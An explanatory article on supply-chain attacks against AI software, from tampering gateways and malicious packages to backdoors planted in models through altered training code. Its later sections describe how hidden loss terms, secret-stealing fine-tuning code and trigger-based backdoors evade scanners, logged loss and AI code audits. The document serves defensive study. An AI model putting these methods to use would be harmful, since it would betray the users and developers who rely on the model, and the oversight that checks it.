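# Supply-chain compromise of AI software components and client applications

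## What AI software is made of and how it gets compromised

A supply-chain compromise is tampering with software before it reaches its user, through something the user already trusts, such as a package store or an automatic update. AI systems are vulnerable to it because a language model depends on ordinary programs to load its weights (the numbers set during training), give it text and act on its output. Someone who tampers with those programs may be able to read what a user types, change what the user sees, or change what the system does on the user's machine, without changing the weights.

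*Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (Ma, Quan and colleagues, 2025) covers 3,859 applications from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and programs built on them. The applications listed 6,089 libraries directly, counting versions separately, and those libraries brought in another 2,773. The paper also covers 1,229 published vulnerabilities in these libraries. A vulnerability is a mistake that an attacker might exploit, whereas a compromise involves code that an attacker added deliberately. Both reach users through the same libraries, so counts of one are sometimes mistaken for evidence of the other.

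### The path of a request

When a developer types a question into a coding assistant, the program that receives it is the AI client, which may be a desktop app, a code editor extension or a command-line tool. The client usually adds standing instructions, earlier turns of the conversation, parts of the project's files and a list of tools the model can call. Any code running inside the client, including its libraries and many kinds of plug-in, may be able to read or change both the question and the added material before they leave the machine.

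The client then looks up where to send the request. According to Anthropic's documentation, a settings file in the user's home folder can supply this address for Claude Code, the company's command-line coding tool. Organisations use this setting to route traffic through their own servers. But the file is ordinary text, and any program that can write to it can redirect the user's conversations without altering the client. A user can notice the change by checking the tool's status screen for an address line. According to Anthropic's page on gateways, this line appears only when a gateway address is set.

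Next, a library prepares the request to be sent over the network. Model companies publish official libraries for this, but some programs use a general-purpose web library instead. Either way, the library handles the question before it is encrypted and the answer after it is decrypted.

Many requests then pass through an AI gateway, a server or library (LiteLLM is one) that forwards requests from many applications to many model providers. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why encryption does not hide the text from a gateway server. The client's encrypted connection ends at the gateway, which opens a second one to the provider, so the prompt, the reply, the credentials and the tool calls are all unencrypted on the gateway. A malicious operator can copy the credentials. The operator can also rewrite a command in the reply, or replace a package name in an install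 command with a look-alike, and can limit these changes to cases where a chosen keyword appears, so that an auditor's test requests reveal no tampering. The client cannot tell from the reply whether the gateway altered it. The paper considers dishonest operators, but anyone who tampers with an honest operator's gateway software gains the same access.

At the provider, inference software uses a chat template to arrange the conversation into one sequence, with markers for who wrote each part. It also converts the text into tokens, the numbered fragments that models process. NVIDIA's *Dynamo Architecture Flow* places both steps in a front-end program that runs before the model. In vLLM, an open-source inference program, the server process that receives requests also tokenizes the text and streams results back, according to vLLM's documentation. Malicious code in this software could insert an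 instruction the user never wrote or change words in the answer, even if the model correctly processed the input it received. Users of a hosted service cannot inspect any of these steps.

The model's output can be prose for the reader or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a command or read a file. The output travels back along the same route, and the client carries out any tool call. Xie and colleagues single out coding agents here because their tools run on the developer's machine with the developer's own authority. An altered command may do harm just by reaching the client, without having to persuade a reader as altered prose would. The client sends the tool's output back to the model, and the loop repeats until there is an answer to show. The code that displays the answer is the last that can change it.

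Running a model on the user's own machine shortens this path. The client, the inference software and the weights all sit on one computer, so no gateway or provider sees the text. But the user has to download and trust much more software, including the inference program, the loader that opens the model file and the tokenizer. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists tokenizers, packages, plug-ins and tool manifests (files that describe the available tools), along with model files, among the things a supply-chain attacker can tamper with. If a tokenizer or loader has been tampered with, replacing it with a clean copy restores the model's normal behaviour. Poisoned weights, however, affect the model in any program that runs it. No provider's security team checks the software on the user's machine, so catching a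 bad copy is left to the user.

### Packages, registries and release pipelines

Programmers install most of this software as packages from a registry, a public store such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. A package that a program needs is called a dependency, and a dependency's own dependencies are called transitive dependencies. The installer fetches all of them automatically, even if the programmer asked for only one package.

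An incident in March 2026 gives a small example. Callum McMahon of the company FutureSearch was testing a plug-in for the code editor Cursor. The plug-in used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools. In simplified form, the chain looked like this:

```
Cursor (code editor and AI client)
└── MCP plug-in
    └── litellm (gateway library)
        └── httpx (sends web requests)
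```

Installing the plug-in automatically installed litellm 1.82.8, which contained code that stole credentials. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reports that a bug in the malware crashed the machine, which led McMahon to find it. Without the bug, the theft could have gone on for longer.

New versions normally reach a registry through a release pipeline, the automated system that builds, tests, signs and publishes them. The registry must check that each upload comes from the project. Traditionally it accepts a long-lived secret token, which works for anyone who holds it. With a newer method called trusted publishing, the registry accepts uploads from one named pipeline, which authenticates with a new short-lived token each time. Signatures and provenance records provide further evidence by documenting who approved a file and where a pipeline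 built it.

### Routes in

The easiest method, which requires no break-in, is to publish a package whose name resembles a popular one and wait for someone to mistype. In an analysis reposted on the site k-reel, the security firm Socket found "suport-color" posing as "supports-color". The same set included three packages that impersonated Claude Code. Another campaign, also described on k-reel, imitated the Python packages requests and Flask with "rsquests" and "tlask".

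An attacker who steals a maintainer's account can reach people who would never install a look-alike by mistake, because the malicious code comes in an update to the genuine package. In September 2025 attackers sent the maintainer Josh Junon a fake email from npm support, took over the account, and published malicious updates to several widely used packages, including the genuine supports-color. Sometimes attackers steal a token instead and don't have to fool the maintainer. The official advisory on litellm, which Openwall (2026) circulated, traces the malicious versions to a token exposed through a compromised copy of Trivy, a security scanner. FutureSearch found no matching release in litellm's public source repository and concluded that somebody had uploaded the package directly to PyPI.

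Attackers can also take over the release pipeline itself. NVD's *CVE-2026-45321* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes how this happened to TanStack, a family of JavaScript packages for building websites. On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in about six minutes. They exploited a misconfigured workflow that ran code from an outsider's proposed change, and used it to plant files in a cache shared with more privileged workflows. They then read the publishing token from the memory of the process running the release job. They never modified the publishing workflow, and the uploads appeared authentic to npm because they came from TanStack's own pipeline.

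A few hours later, malicious versions of the AI company Mistral's official client libraries appeared. GitLab's *GHSA-wx9m-wx4f-4cmg* (2026) records that the source repository had no commit, release or pipeline run matching the malicious Python version, so comparing the registry with the repository would have revealed a problem. In TanStack's case, checking whether the upload came from the right pipeline would not have revealed the compromise, because it did.

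Self-spreading malware links the two incidents. According to Akamai, the original Shai-Hulud worm of September 2025 stole a publishing token, listed every package the token could reach, inserted malicious code into each and republished them. Any victim who maintained packages then became a new source of infection. The May 2026 wave instead started from TanStack's pipeline, without a stolen credential. Mistral (2026) found that its own case involved an affected developer device, with no impact on the company's infrastructure. GitHub, the code-hosting company that runs npm, sees a common pattern in the past year's attacks, in which the attacker compromises one project, steals credentials there and uses them to reach more projects.

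Muncaster (2026), in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, reported on another such worm in August. On the same day, TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* gave a count more than three times as large. Neither count measures how many machines ran the malware. The two billion monthly installs measure how popular the packages were, which is a poor guide to infections.

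### When the code runs

A malicious package does nothing until some program runs it, and the moment at which that happens largely settles who is exposed.

A compromised package can run malicious code as early as installation. Packages on npm can include scripts for jobs such as compiling a component, and until recently npm ran these automatically during installation, even for transitive dependencies the user had never heard of. GitHub called them the "single largest code-execution surface in the npm ecosystem", according to The Hacker News' *GitHub to Disable npm Install Scripts by Default* (2026). Attackers liked these scripts because they ran even if nobody used the package. In June, GitHub (2026) announced that npm version 12 would run only the scripts a project had explicitly allowed. That version came out in July, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation*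 (2026).

Malicious code can also run when a program imports (loads) the package, so blocking install scripts does not stop it. The malicious Python library from Mistral worked this way, and only on Linux. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update*, LiteLLM users were safe from that attack because LiteLLM sends requests to Mistral through httpx and never installs or imports Mistral's library. In September, Antipov (2026), in *Один червь одновременно захватил npm и PyPI*, reported on a worm in both npm and PyPI that activated only when someone ran the code in the ordinary way. This would be consistent with attackers adapting to npm's new default, but one worm is thin evidence for a trend, and import-time attacks on Python were already common by then.

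The third trigger, starting Python, is broader still. Each time Python starts, it reads configuration files called .pth files from installed packages and executes some of their lines. According to Python's documentation, this happens even if nothing uses the package. Version 1.82.8 of litellm included such a file, so any program, even one unrelated to AI, launched the malware if it started the copy of Python where litellm was installed. The malware started Python again to do its work, which launched another copy of the malware, and this repeated until the machine ran out of memory.

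Python's developers are phasing out executable lines in .pth files over three years. The replacement, a proposal called PEP 829, requires packages to name the function to be run, so that a reviewer can see it. Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *What is PEP 829?* dates the proposal's acceptance to 24 April 2026, a month after the litellm attack. The Python Steering Council, which accepted it, asked for the text to acknowledge that a malicious installed package can still run code at start-up.

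### What the attacker gets

Descriptions of these incidents tend to say that a package "was compromised" and leave it there, which runs together three rather different results.

One consequence of a compromise is stolen credentials. The litellm malware collected login keys for remote machines, cloud passwords, database passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, and sent them to a server unrelated to LiteLLM. Such theft can cause severe losses without changing how the AI system answers.

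Behaviour tampering is a compromise meant to change what an AI system says or does. The clearest counts come from gateways. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites a measurement by Liu and colleagues of 428 gateway services, of which 9 injected malicious tool calls and 18 abused credentials that passed through them. Only the tool-call injections are behaviour tampering. These services may have been dishonest from the start, so the counts are better evidence of how gateway operators misuse their position than of how often attackers break into honest gateways.

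Finally, a compromise can give attackers access they can use to reach the next target. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* describes how attackers got from Trivy to LiteLLM this way. The litellm malware then tried to install a backdoor on every machine in the victim's server cluster. JFrog found that the May 2026 worm searched each victim for npm publishing access and used it to release infected packages. OSV's *MAL-2026-3608* (2026) records similar behaviour for the malicious Mistral library.

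One result can lead to another. An attacker who steals a publishing token can use it to get into another project, and perhaps then to change how someone's assistant behaves. Malware may also not use all the access it has. The litellm malware arrived inside a library that carries prompts and replies, so it was well placed to alter them, but FutureSearch's account of the payload describes it collecting secrets, sending them off and spreading, and describes no attempt to alter replies.

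### What is in dispute

People who accept all of the above still disagree about three things.

Sources disagree about whether attackers who get inside AI software change its behaviour or take credentials as they would from any other program. The measurements so far are mixed. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 gateway services and found no confirmed cases of injected content in 3,332 responses, although four services returned tool calls that the request had disabled. Their test requests were harmless and self-contained, and they warn that such requests may not trigger attacks that depend on tools, credentials or longer conversations.

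The Mistral and TanStack uploads support different conclusions about whether software developers' existing controls are good enough, if people use them. The Mistral upload left a mismatch that a routine check could catch, but the TanStack upload came through a control that was working as designed.

They also disagree about whether the memory of a running AI client is a separate problem. A program on the user's machine might alter the client's data or code in memory without changing any files on disk, so checking the files would not reveal the change. This could require its own defences, but treating it separately could add little if a program able to do this could just as well have edited the settings file.

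## The case that this is ordinary software supply-chain security

Many software security practitioners think AI has given attackers new targets without changing the problem. They argue that a gateway, a desktop client or an inference server is a program like any other, and that attackers get into it by methods older than language models. If they are right, most of the defences already exist, and the remaining work is to get people to use them.

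Google engineers make this case most explicitly. In *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) compare training a model to building a program, with the datasets and training code as the source and the finished model as the package. They see "no need to reinvent the wheel" and write that two existing systems for controlling what gets built and run "address nearly every risk" in their paper. Maruseac (2024), one of these engineers, gave the same advice in slides for a webinar on securing language models. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, supports several of the tools described below and likewise says that they "can be extended" to machine learning.

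Some support for this view comes from research on what is new about AI security. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang limit their survey to vulnerabilities that language models create, amplify or transform. Yet the defences they list against a supply-chain attacker all come from ordinary software: signed files, sandboxes, lists of components, dependency scanning and reproducible builds. In *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) matched ten well-known risks of language models to a general catalogue of software weaknesses. Supply-chain compromise matched existing entries, including one for downloading code without checking its integrity, whereas misinformation had no direct match. They also argue that language models make many old weaknesses worse, so their work only partly supports this view.

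Perhaps the best argument is that checks on delivered software do not depend on what the attacker wants. If someone alters a package, its fingerprint changes whether the new code steals a password or rewrites a user's prompt. Behaviour tampering would then need no special defence at the point of delivery.

Chaudhuri and colleagues list some differences between AI and other software. Datasets change without getting a new version number, they are too large for people to review, and training often involves manual steps that nobody records in one place. But these are problems with data and training. Developers of gateways, clients and inference software can keep their code in version control and build it with a script, as other developers do. The argument therefore fits this software better than it fits the models that Google's paper is mainly about.

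### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's reply

The oldest precedent shows why reading source code is not enough to rule out a backdoor. A compiler turns source code, which programmers can read, into an executable file, which the machine runs and hardly anyone reads. In 1974 a US Air Force review of Multics, an early operating system, pointed out that someone could hide a backdoor in a compiler. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, read the review, built such a backdoor, and explained it in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984).

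Ken Thompson started with a program that prints an exact copy of its own source code. Such a program can also contain and reproduce any amount of extra text.

Next, he showed that a compiler can contain information that is missing from its source code. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it compiles, so each version compiles the next. Suppose they want it to accept a new symbol for the vertical tab character, whose code is 11. They write 11 into the compiler's source, compile it and install the result. They can then replace the 11 in the source with the new symbol, because the installed compiler already translates that symbol into 11. The number no longer appears in the source, but every later compiler still contains it.

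Finally, Thompson combined the two ideas. He altered the compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it made that program accept a password he knew. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he added a second alteration, which used the self-copying trick to insert both alterations whenever the compiler compiled itself. He could then compile this version once, install it and delete both alterations from the source. The source of both programs was now clean, but compiling either one produced a program with a backdoor. Thompson concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" protects people from untrusted code.

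For *Running the "Reflections on Trusting Trust" Compiler* (2023), Cox obtained the original code from Thompson, 99 lines plus a 20-line script, and ran it. Thompson had let another group at Bell Labs copy the altered compiler, and that group noticed that it grew each time it compiled itself. A bug in the backdoor caused the growth. The group ended up with a clean compiler without working out what had been wrong with the old one.

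AI software has its own compilers, which turn the description of a model into instructions for graphics processors. The lesson also applies to AI clients, because users cannot tell from published source code what is in the installer they download.

For two decades most people thought this attack had no answer. Schneier (2006), in *Countering "Trusting Trust"*, wrote that "everyone knows that there's no defense", and then introduced one by David A. Wheeler. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed it in full. The method uses an independent compiler to check the suspect one. Take the simple case in which the suspect compiler A compiled itself from source code s, and call the independent compiler T:

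```
B = T(s)     T compiles A's source code
C = B(s)     the result, B, compiles the same source code
Is C identical to A, bit for bit?
```

Compiling the source code s with a second compiler, T, produces B. B differs from A, the compiler being tested, because T and A generate different machine code. But A and B are both supposed to do what s describes, so they should produce the same output when they compile s. B produces C, and A reproduces itself. If A contains a self-copying backdoor that is absent from s, C and A will not match. To escape detection, the attacker would need to have put a matching backdoor in T, which the defender chooses, possibly after the attack. T can be slow or even malicious, as long as its malicious behavior does not affect this test.

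Wheeler proved formally that the method works under stated assumptions and demonstrated it on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and one that had been deliberately corrupted. The method needs a compiler that always produces the same output from the same input. A match shows only that the executable corresponds to its source code, so someone still has to read the source to check for harmful behavior.

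### Attacks since 2015

In 2015 a much cruder attack on a compiler reached millions of people. Xcode, Apple's program for building iPhone apps, was nearly three gigabytes and could be slow to download from Apple in China, so some developers there used copies from a file-sharing service. An attacker had posted altered copies that added hidden code to every app they built, without changing the developers' source code. Palo Alto Networks' *Novel Malware XcodeGhost Modifies Xcode, Infects Apple iOS Apps and Hits App Store* describes two infected apps that passed Apple's review and attributes this to how little the added code did. The code mostly collected basic details about the device. Chinese developers discovered the malware and warned others. Checking the signature on the altered Xcode would have revealed the extra files.

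Vice's *The Fortnite Trial Is Exposing Details About the Biggest iPhone Hack* reports, citing emails between Apple staff, that 128 million customers had downloaded more than 2,500 apps affected by the XcodeGhost malware. Apple knew of no malicious use. Palo Alto Networks' *More Details on the XcodeGhost Malware and Affected iOS Apps* withdrew an earlier statement that the malware could steal iCloud passwords, but added that changing a few lines of its code would have made this possible. Any AI client has the same weakness if its developers build it with tools from an unofficial source, and reviewing the client's own code would not reveal the problem.

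The event-stream attack of 2018 began when a volunteer asked to maintain event-stream, a JavaScript package, and its author handed it over. The package had about two million downloads a week, according to Arvanitis, Ntousakis and colleagues in *A Systematic Analysis of the Event-Stream Incident*. The volunteer then added a new dependency, flatmap-stream. As CNCF's *The event-stream vulnerability* explains, the copy of flatmap-stream on GitHub looked innocent, but the package on npm contained additional code. The npm registry did not require the two to match. The additional code targeted only the Copay bitcoin wallet, so most people who installed it would have seen nothing unusual.

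A developer found the malicious code after seeing a strange warning from another program. Snyk's *A Post-Mortem of the Malicious event-stream backdoor* (2018) dates the public report to 20 November and the removal of flatmap-stream to 26 November. npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* adds that the registry took ownership of event-stream. An attacker could use the same method against AI software by adding malicious code to a common library and having it run only when a particular AI client or gateway loads the library.

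The 2020 SolarWinds attack showed that attackers could tamper with software after the source code was written but before the finished program was signed. SolarWinds made Orion, a program for monitoring networks. Intruders put malware on the company's build server. When an Orion build started, the malware swapped in an altered source file, then restored the original afterwards, so the repository looked clean. SolarWinds signed the resulting update, and about 18,000 customers received it through the normal channel, though the attackers broke into only a small fraction of them. The security company FireEye found the backdoor in December while investigating a break-in to its own network. An AI company that builds and signs a desktop client on its own servers depends on the security of those servers just as SolarWinds did.

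The security researcher Alex Birsan published a different kind of attack in 2021, called dependency confusion. Many companies use private packages whose names nobody has registered publicly. Birsan uploaded harmless public packages under the same names with higher version numbers. Some installers checked both the private and public sources and took the higher version. His code ran inside more than 35 organisations, including Apple and Microsoft, all of which had permitted such tests through bug-bounty programmes or private agreements. The installers were following their rules, so no check had failed. In December 2022 an attacker used the same weakness against PyTorch, a widely used library for training models. For several days, people who installed its test version on Linux received a malicious package called torchtriton from PyPI instead of the genuine one from PyTorch's own store.

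The 2023 attack on 3CX is probably the closest precedent for an AI desktop client. An employee of 3CX, which sold a business phone system with a desktop app, had installed a compromised trading program, and attackers used it to reach the systems where 3CX built its app. They altered a media library that shipped with the app, and 3CX signed and distributed the altered version as an ordinary update. Customers' security software began to flag the app in late March, but some customers at first took the warnings for false alarms. AI desktop apps also bundle third-party libraries and update themselves with files signed by their makers.

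The attack on XZ Utils, compression software that Lasse Collin maintained without pay, took much longer. Cox describes in *Fifty Years of Open Source Software Supply Chain Security* how an attacker using the name Jia Tan began sending small, useful improvements in late 2021. Other accounts, apparently run by the same attacker, then complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to hand over control. By 2023 Jia Tan was publishing releases.

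The target was sshd, the program that handles remote logins on most Linux machines. The original sshd did not use XZ, but Debian and some related systems had modified it to load another library, which in turn loaded one from XZ. The attacker hid the backdoor inside files that looked like test data, and included the lines that activated it in the release archive but not in the source repository. Enck (2026) lists a preparatory step from June 2023, when the attacker changed the builds used for automated bug-hunting to switch off a feature that the backdoor later relied on.

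In March 2024 Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, noticed that sshd was using more processing power than normal and traced the cause to a backdoor in a new release of XZ Utils, a compression library. Few Linux systems had adopted the release by then. AI gateways and inference software also depend on small libraries whose maintainers most users have never heard of.

Cox stresses that Freund found the XZ backdoor essentially by accident. The event-stream attack and Thompson's compiler backdoor at Bell Labs were discovered in much the same way. Supporters of the ordinary-security view can fairly take this as a reason to deploy better checks. The known cases may also be a poor sample of all attacks, because an attack without a visible side effect could have gone unnoticed.

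### What the controls guarantee

Some of the controls below existed before the attacks they might have stopped, but each new attack strengthened the case for using them. These controls guarantee less than their names suggest.

The simplest control is to pin dependencies, which means naming the exact version to install instead of accepting the newest. A pin can include a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents, and the installer refuses any file with a different fingerprint. This guarantees that the file is the same one recorded earlier, but not that the recorded file was safe. The programming language Go, whose development Cox led, has a public database of hashes for its public packages, so everyone who asks for a given version gets the same contents. Cox notes that similar checks in Debian forced the XZ attacker to publish a new release, because the checks would have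 caught a change to an old one. In *Open-Source Supply Chain Security*, Cox (2026) wants npm to stop fetching the latest version of everything by default.

Code signing guarantees that the holder of a particular key approved a file and that nobody has changed it since. SolarWinds and 3CX both signed malicious updates, so a valid signature is weak evidence that the contents are safe. Signing has also been a chore because developers have to protect a key for years. Hugging Face lets people sign uploads with such keys, but Chaudhuri and colleagues report that few do and attribute this to the work of managing keys.

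Sigstore, a free signing service, removes most of that work. A developer logs in with an existing account, gets a key that expires within minutes and signs the file. Sigstore then records the signature in a public log designed so that nobody can secretly change old entries. Users learn which account signed the file and when. A thief who takes over the account can sign as its owner, but owners can find signatures they never made if they search the log. OpenSSF describes a trial of the same tools on Kaggle, a site that hosts models, where signatures tie each model to its author's identity. Even a 14-gigabyte model can be signed in about two seconds, according to Sigstore's *model transparency*.

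Google (2023) describes signatures as a way to verify that nobody replaced a file, and provenance as a record of what went into it and how it was built. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) sets levels for provenance records. Google based SLSA on an internal system that lets a program run in its data centres only if several people approved the code and an approved build system produced it. At SLSA's first build level, a project supplies provenance, but whoever runs the build could falsify it. At level 2, a hosted build service generates and signs the record. At level 3, the service also prevents builds from influencing one another and keeps its signing keys out of reach of the project's own build instructions. If the service itself is sound, level 3 guarantees that the package came from the stated source through the stated process, although that source may still be malicious.

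The in-toto system links the steps of a software release, such as testing, building and packaging. The project's owner signs a plan that sets out the steps and who may carry out each one. Whoever carries out a step signs a record of the files that went in and came out. The user's software then checks that every step took place and that the output of each matches the input of the next. This exposes a file swapped between steps, but not a malicious change that an authorised person or machine makes during their own step.

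The Update Framework (TUF) protects the way programs find their updates. An old version keeps its valid signature even after someone discovers a security hole in it, so an attacker could keep offering that version to users. TUF adds signed lists of current versions with expiry dates, which let the updater detect an outdated version. It also divides authority among several keys, and the most important decisions can require more than one, so a single stolen key does limited damage. TUF guarantees that users get the current files the project's key holders approved, including any bad update they approved by mistake.

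With most of these records, users still have to trust somebody's account of the build. With a reproducible build they can check it, because anyone who compiles the same source code in the specified way gets an identical file. This is hard to achieve because details such as the time, the folder name or the machine's name often end up in the output. Go's own tools now meet this standard. Independent people can rebuild a release and compare the files, which would expose a swap like the one at SolarWinds unless the attacker had also reached their machines. If they all use the same corrupted compiler, they will all get the same corrupted result, a problem that Wheeler's method solves. Outsiders can't check a closed-source AI client this way because they don't have its source code.

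A software bill of materials is a list of the components in a program. It became more attractive after December 2021, when researchers disclosed a serious vulnerability in Log4j, a Java library that sat as many as twelve layers deep in other software. Most companies took weeks or months to find where they were using it and install the fix. A complete and accurate list makes that search quick, but it does not stop anyone from installing a bad component.

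In a 2026 lecture, Cox asks why registries bother with two-factor login if a stolen token is enough to publish on its own. Trusted publishing, described in the previous section, leaves no long-lived token to steal and guarantees that an upload came from the named pipeline. But anyone who takes over the pipeline can publish through it, as the attackers who compromised TanStack did.

Setting the precedents against these controls shows how much depends on choosing the right one:

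| Attack | A check that could have exposed it | A check it passed or would have passed |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson's compiler | Diverse double-compiling | Reading the source code |
| XcodeGhost | Apple's signature on Xcode | Developers' signatures on their finished apps |
| event-stream | Comparing the npm package with its source | Publishing rights, which the attacker legitimately held |
| SolarWinds | Rebuilding the update on a separate, clean system | The company's signature |
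| Dependency confusion | Pinned hashes | Provenance for the attacker's own package |
| 3CX | Rebuilding the app on a separate, clean system | The company's signature |
| XZ Utils | Regenerating the release archive from the repository | The new maintainer's signature |

A determined attacker would have adapted to some of these checks. The new maintainers of event-stream and XZ could have put all their malicious code in the public repository so that the package matched its source, but somebody would then have been more likely to read the code.

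### What this view predicts

If AI software has an ordinary supply-chain problem, losses from compromised AI components should fall as these controls spread, even without new controls specific to AI. This prediction depends on people using the controls properly. A signature helps only if someone checks it, and XcodeGhost spread among developers who could have checked one.

This view also does not predict that attacks will stop. None of these controls reliably keeps out a patient impostor who earns a maintainer's trust. Cox estimates that the XZ operation probably cost less than a million dollars for two years of an engineer's time, plus perhaps another million for the backdoor, and that success could have been worth billions. Better controls might therefore mainly push attackers towards slower and more expensive methods, which would still be worthwhile if the target were valuable enough.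 For this reason, Cox also wants more money for the volunteers who maintain such projects. The same reasoning would apply to small libraries inside popular AI clients.

A fair test of this view would compare AI packages with other packages that are equally popular and have equally good controls. If the view is right, the two groups should be compromised at similar rates, and most compromises should happen where a control was missing or unused. The view would be weakened if well-protected AI projects kept being compromised in ways that similar non-AI projects were not, or if attackers often changed what AI systems do without altering any file that these controls check.

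## The case for a new problem in training and compiler code

The ordinary-security view relies on the fact that tampering changes a file's fingerprint. But a training library produces a model's weights, and a compiler produces the version of the model that people run. People keep using these outputs long after they have updated or deleted the software that made them. If someone had tampered with that software, the damage could remain in the model, and a scan of the model might not find it.

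According to *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026), scanners for downloaded models look for code that runs when a program opens the file and do not inspect how the model will behave later. This makes them weak at detecting behaviour that appears only in certain circumstances, which looks like any other ability until those circumstances arise.

### Blind backdoors

A backdoor in a model is hidden behaviour that a particular input, the trigger, switches on. The best-known way to plant one through training software is to change how the software calculates the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answers are. Training adjusts the model's weights to make this number smaller, so anyone who controls the calculation also controls what the model learns.

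In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021) altered only the loss calculation in training code. They call the attack blind because the attacker cannot change the training data, watch the training or see the finished model. The attacker only has to get the altered code into a library that other people use for training.

Whenever the library calculates the loss, the added code copies the current batch of examples. It puts the trigger on the copies, for instance by changing a few pixels, and gives them the answers the attacker wants. It then returns a weighted sum of two losses:

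```
loss = a × (loss on the main task) + b × (loss on the hidden task)
```

The difficulty is in setting a and b. If b is too large, the model gets worse at its real job and somebody may notice. If it is too small, the model never learns the hidden task. The attacker cannot find good values by trial and error without seeing the training, so the code calculates new ones as training goes on, using an existing method called the Multiple Gradient Descent Algorithm. For each task it works out a gradient, a list of numbers showing how a small change in each weight would affect that task's loss. With g as the gradient for the main task and h for the hidden task, it solves:

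```
minimise ‖a·g + b·h‖²   where a and b are at least 0 and a + b = 1
```

The method finds the shortest weighted average of the two gradients. Unless that average is zero, a small enough step in the opposite direction reduces both losses. The method also keeps one task from dominating the other. For example, if the two gradients are at right angles, the longer one gets the smaller weight.

The experiments covered images and text. Each pair of figures compares a model trained with clean code to one trained with the tampered code:

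| Main task | Trigger | Hidden task | Accuracy on main task | Accuracy on hidden task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects | A single pixel | Always answer "hen" | 69.1% → 68.9% | 0% → 99% |
| Reading two digits | A pattern of pixels | Add or multiply the digits | 95.8% → 96.0% | 1% → 95% |
| Counting people in a photo | A pattern of pixels | Identify a person | 87.3% → 86.9% | 4% → 62% |
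| Judging film reviews | A person's name | Always answer "positive" | 91.4% → 91.3% | 53% → 98% |

The tampering barely affected the main task, so a team that tested only for accuracy would have had no reason to suspect it. The people-counting model was the least accurate at its hidden task, but that task was the most different from its main one. In the film-review case, the attacker does not need to alter the input, because reviewers will mention the name on their own.

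An attacker can add a third term to the loss that penalises the model for anything a known detector would notice. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* reports that a blind attack could evade every defence known at the time. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also suggested a new defence, in which a trusted party publishes a signed description of the correct loss calculation and the training system checks each calculation against it. They acknowledged that a person reading the code could find the tampering. The tests supplied with popular training libraries were less likely to find it, because they checked the shape of the loss but not its value.

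### The same idea in language models

Those models are old, and small by today's standards. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that code can still do this to language models, even in a setting that many people consider safe. The victim downloads a model and fine-tunes it (trains it further) on private records, using a machine with no network connection.

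The code that comes with a model can be used to steal secrets from the data it is fine-tuned on. Many models on Hugging Face have an unusual design and need their own Python files to load. Li and colleagues found that nearly half of the 60 top text-generation models required users to run such code. In their attack, the model's publisher hides extra logic in these files. During fine-tuning, this logic searches for text resembling passwords and access keys, pairs each one with a numbered query, and trains the model to answer that query with the secret. When the victim offers the model to the public, the attacker sends the queries one after another. Each answer includes a check code, so the attacker can tell a real secret from one the model has made up.

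A victim watching the loss during training would see little unusual. The code adds a term to the loss whose value is always zero but whose gradient is not, so the extra training changes the weights without directly changing the logged loss. The researchers planted artificial secrets in the data at about the density of sensitive text in a collection of real emails. On a three-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama, the attacker recovered between 98% and 100% of the secrets exactly, depending on the task, while performance on the victim's own task fell by less than 3%. When the researchers nearly doubled the density of secrets, the success rate fell to 67%.

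Four standard code-scanning tools raised no alerts. Li and colleagues also had AI models audit the code, 20 times with Gemini 3 Pro and 10 times with GPT-5.6 Sol. None of the 30 audits recognised the attack, though the models did find the code non-standard. The malicious logic is still in the source, however, and Li and colleagues say that a person who traced how data moves through the code might find it. The attack also made training 13.8% slower.

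Differentially private training, which limits how much a model can learn from any one example, stopped the attack completely. But when the aim was to teach the model something new, it also removed more than half of the victim's gain from fine-tuning. Because the attacker's code runs in the same program, that code could also detect this protection and turn it off.

### Data order and random numbers

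Training software sets the order in which the model receives its training examples, and an attacker can exploit that without altering any of them. The attacker arranges ordinary examples into batches whose combined effect on the weights resembles that of poisoned ones, so an audit of the data would find nothing wrong. *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) compares such an attack, published by Shumailov and others in 2021, with several other backdoors in image models. The reordering attack succeeded 45% of the time on average, with results from 16% to 91%, whereas each of the others averaged at least 89%. Reordering therefore looks less dependable, though the comparison is rough because the experiments used different models and data.

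Random numbers are a more worrying target, at least in theory. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) proves two results about random numbers and about backdoors in general.

The paper's first result is a theorem that assumes secure digital signatures exist, as much of internet security already does. An attacker can take any model that sorts inputs into two classes and add a test that reverses the answer when small details of the input contain a valid signature, which only the holder of a secret key can make. Suppose an inspector can send inputs to the original and altered models and see the answers, but cannot look inside either model. Under the theorem, no feasible amount of computing gives the inspector more than a negligible chance of finding even one input on which the two models disagree.

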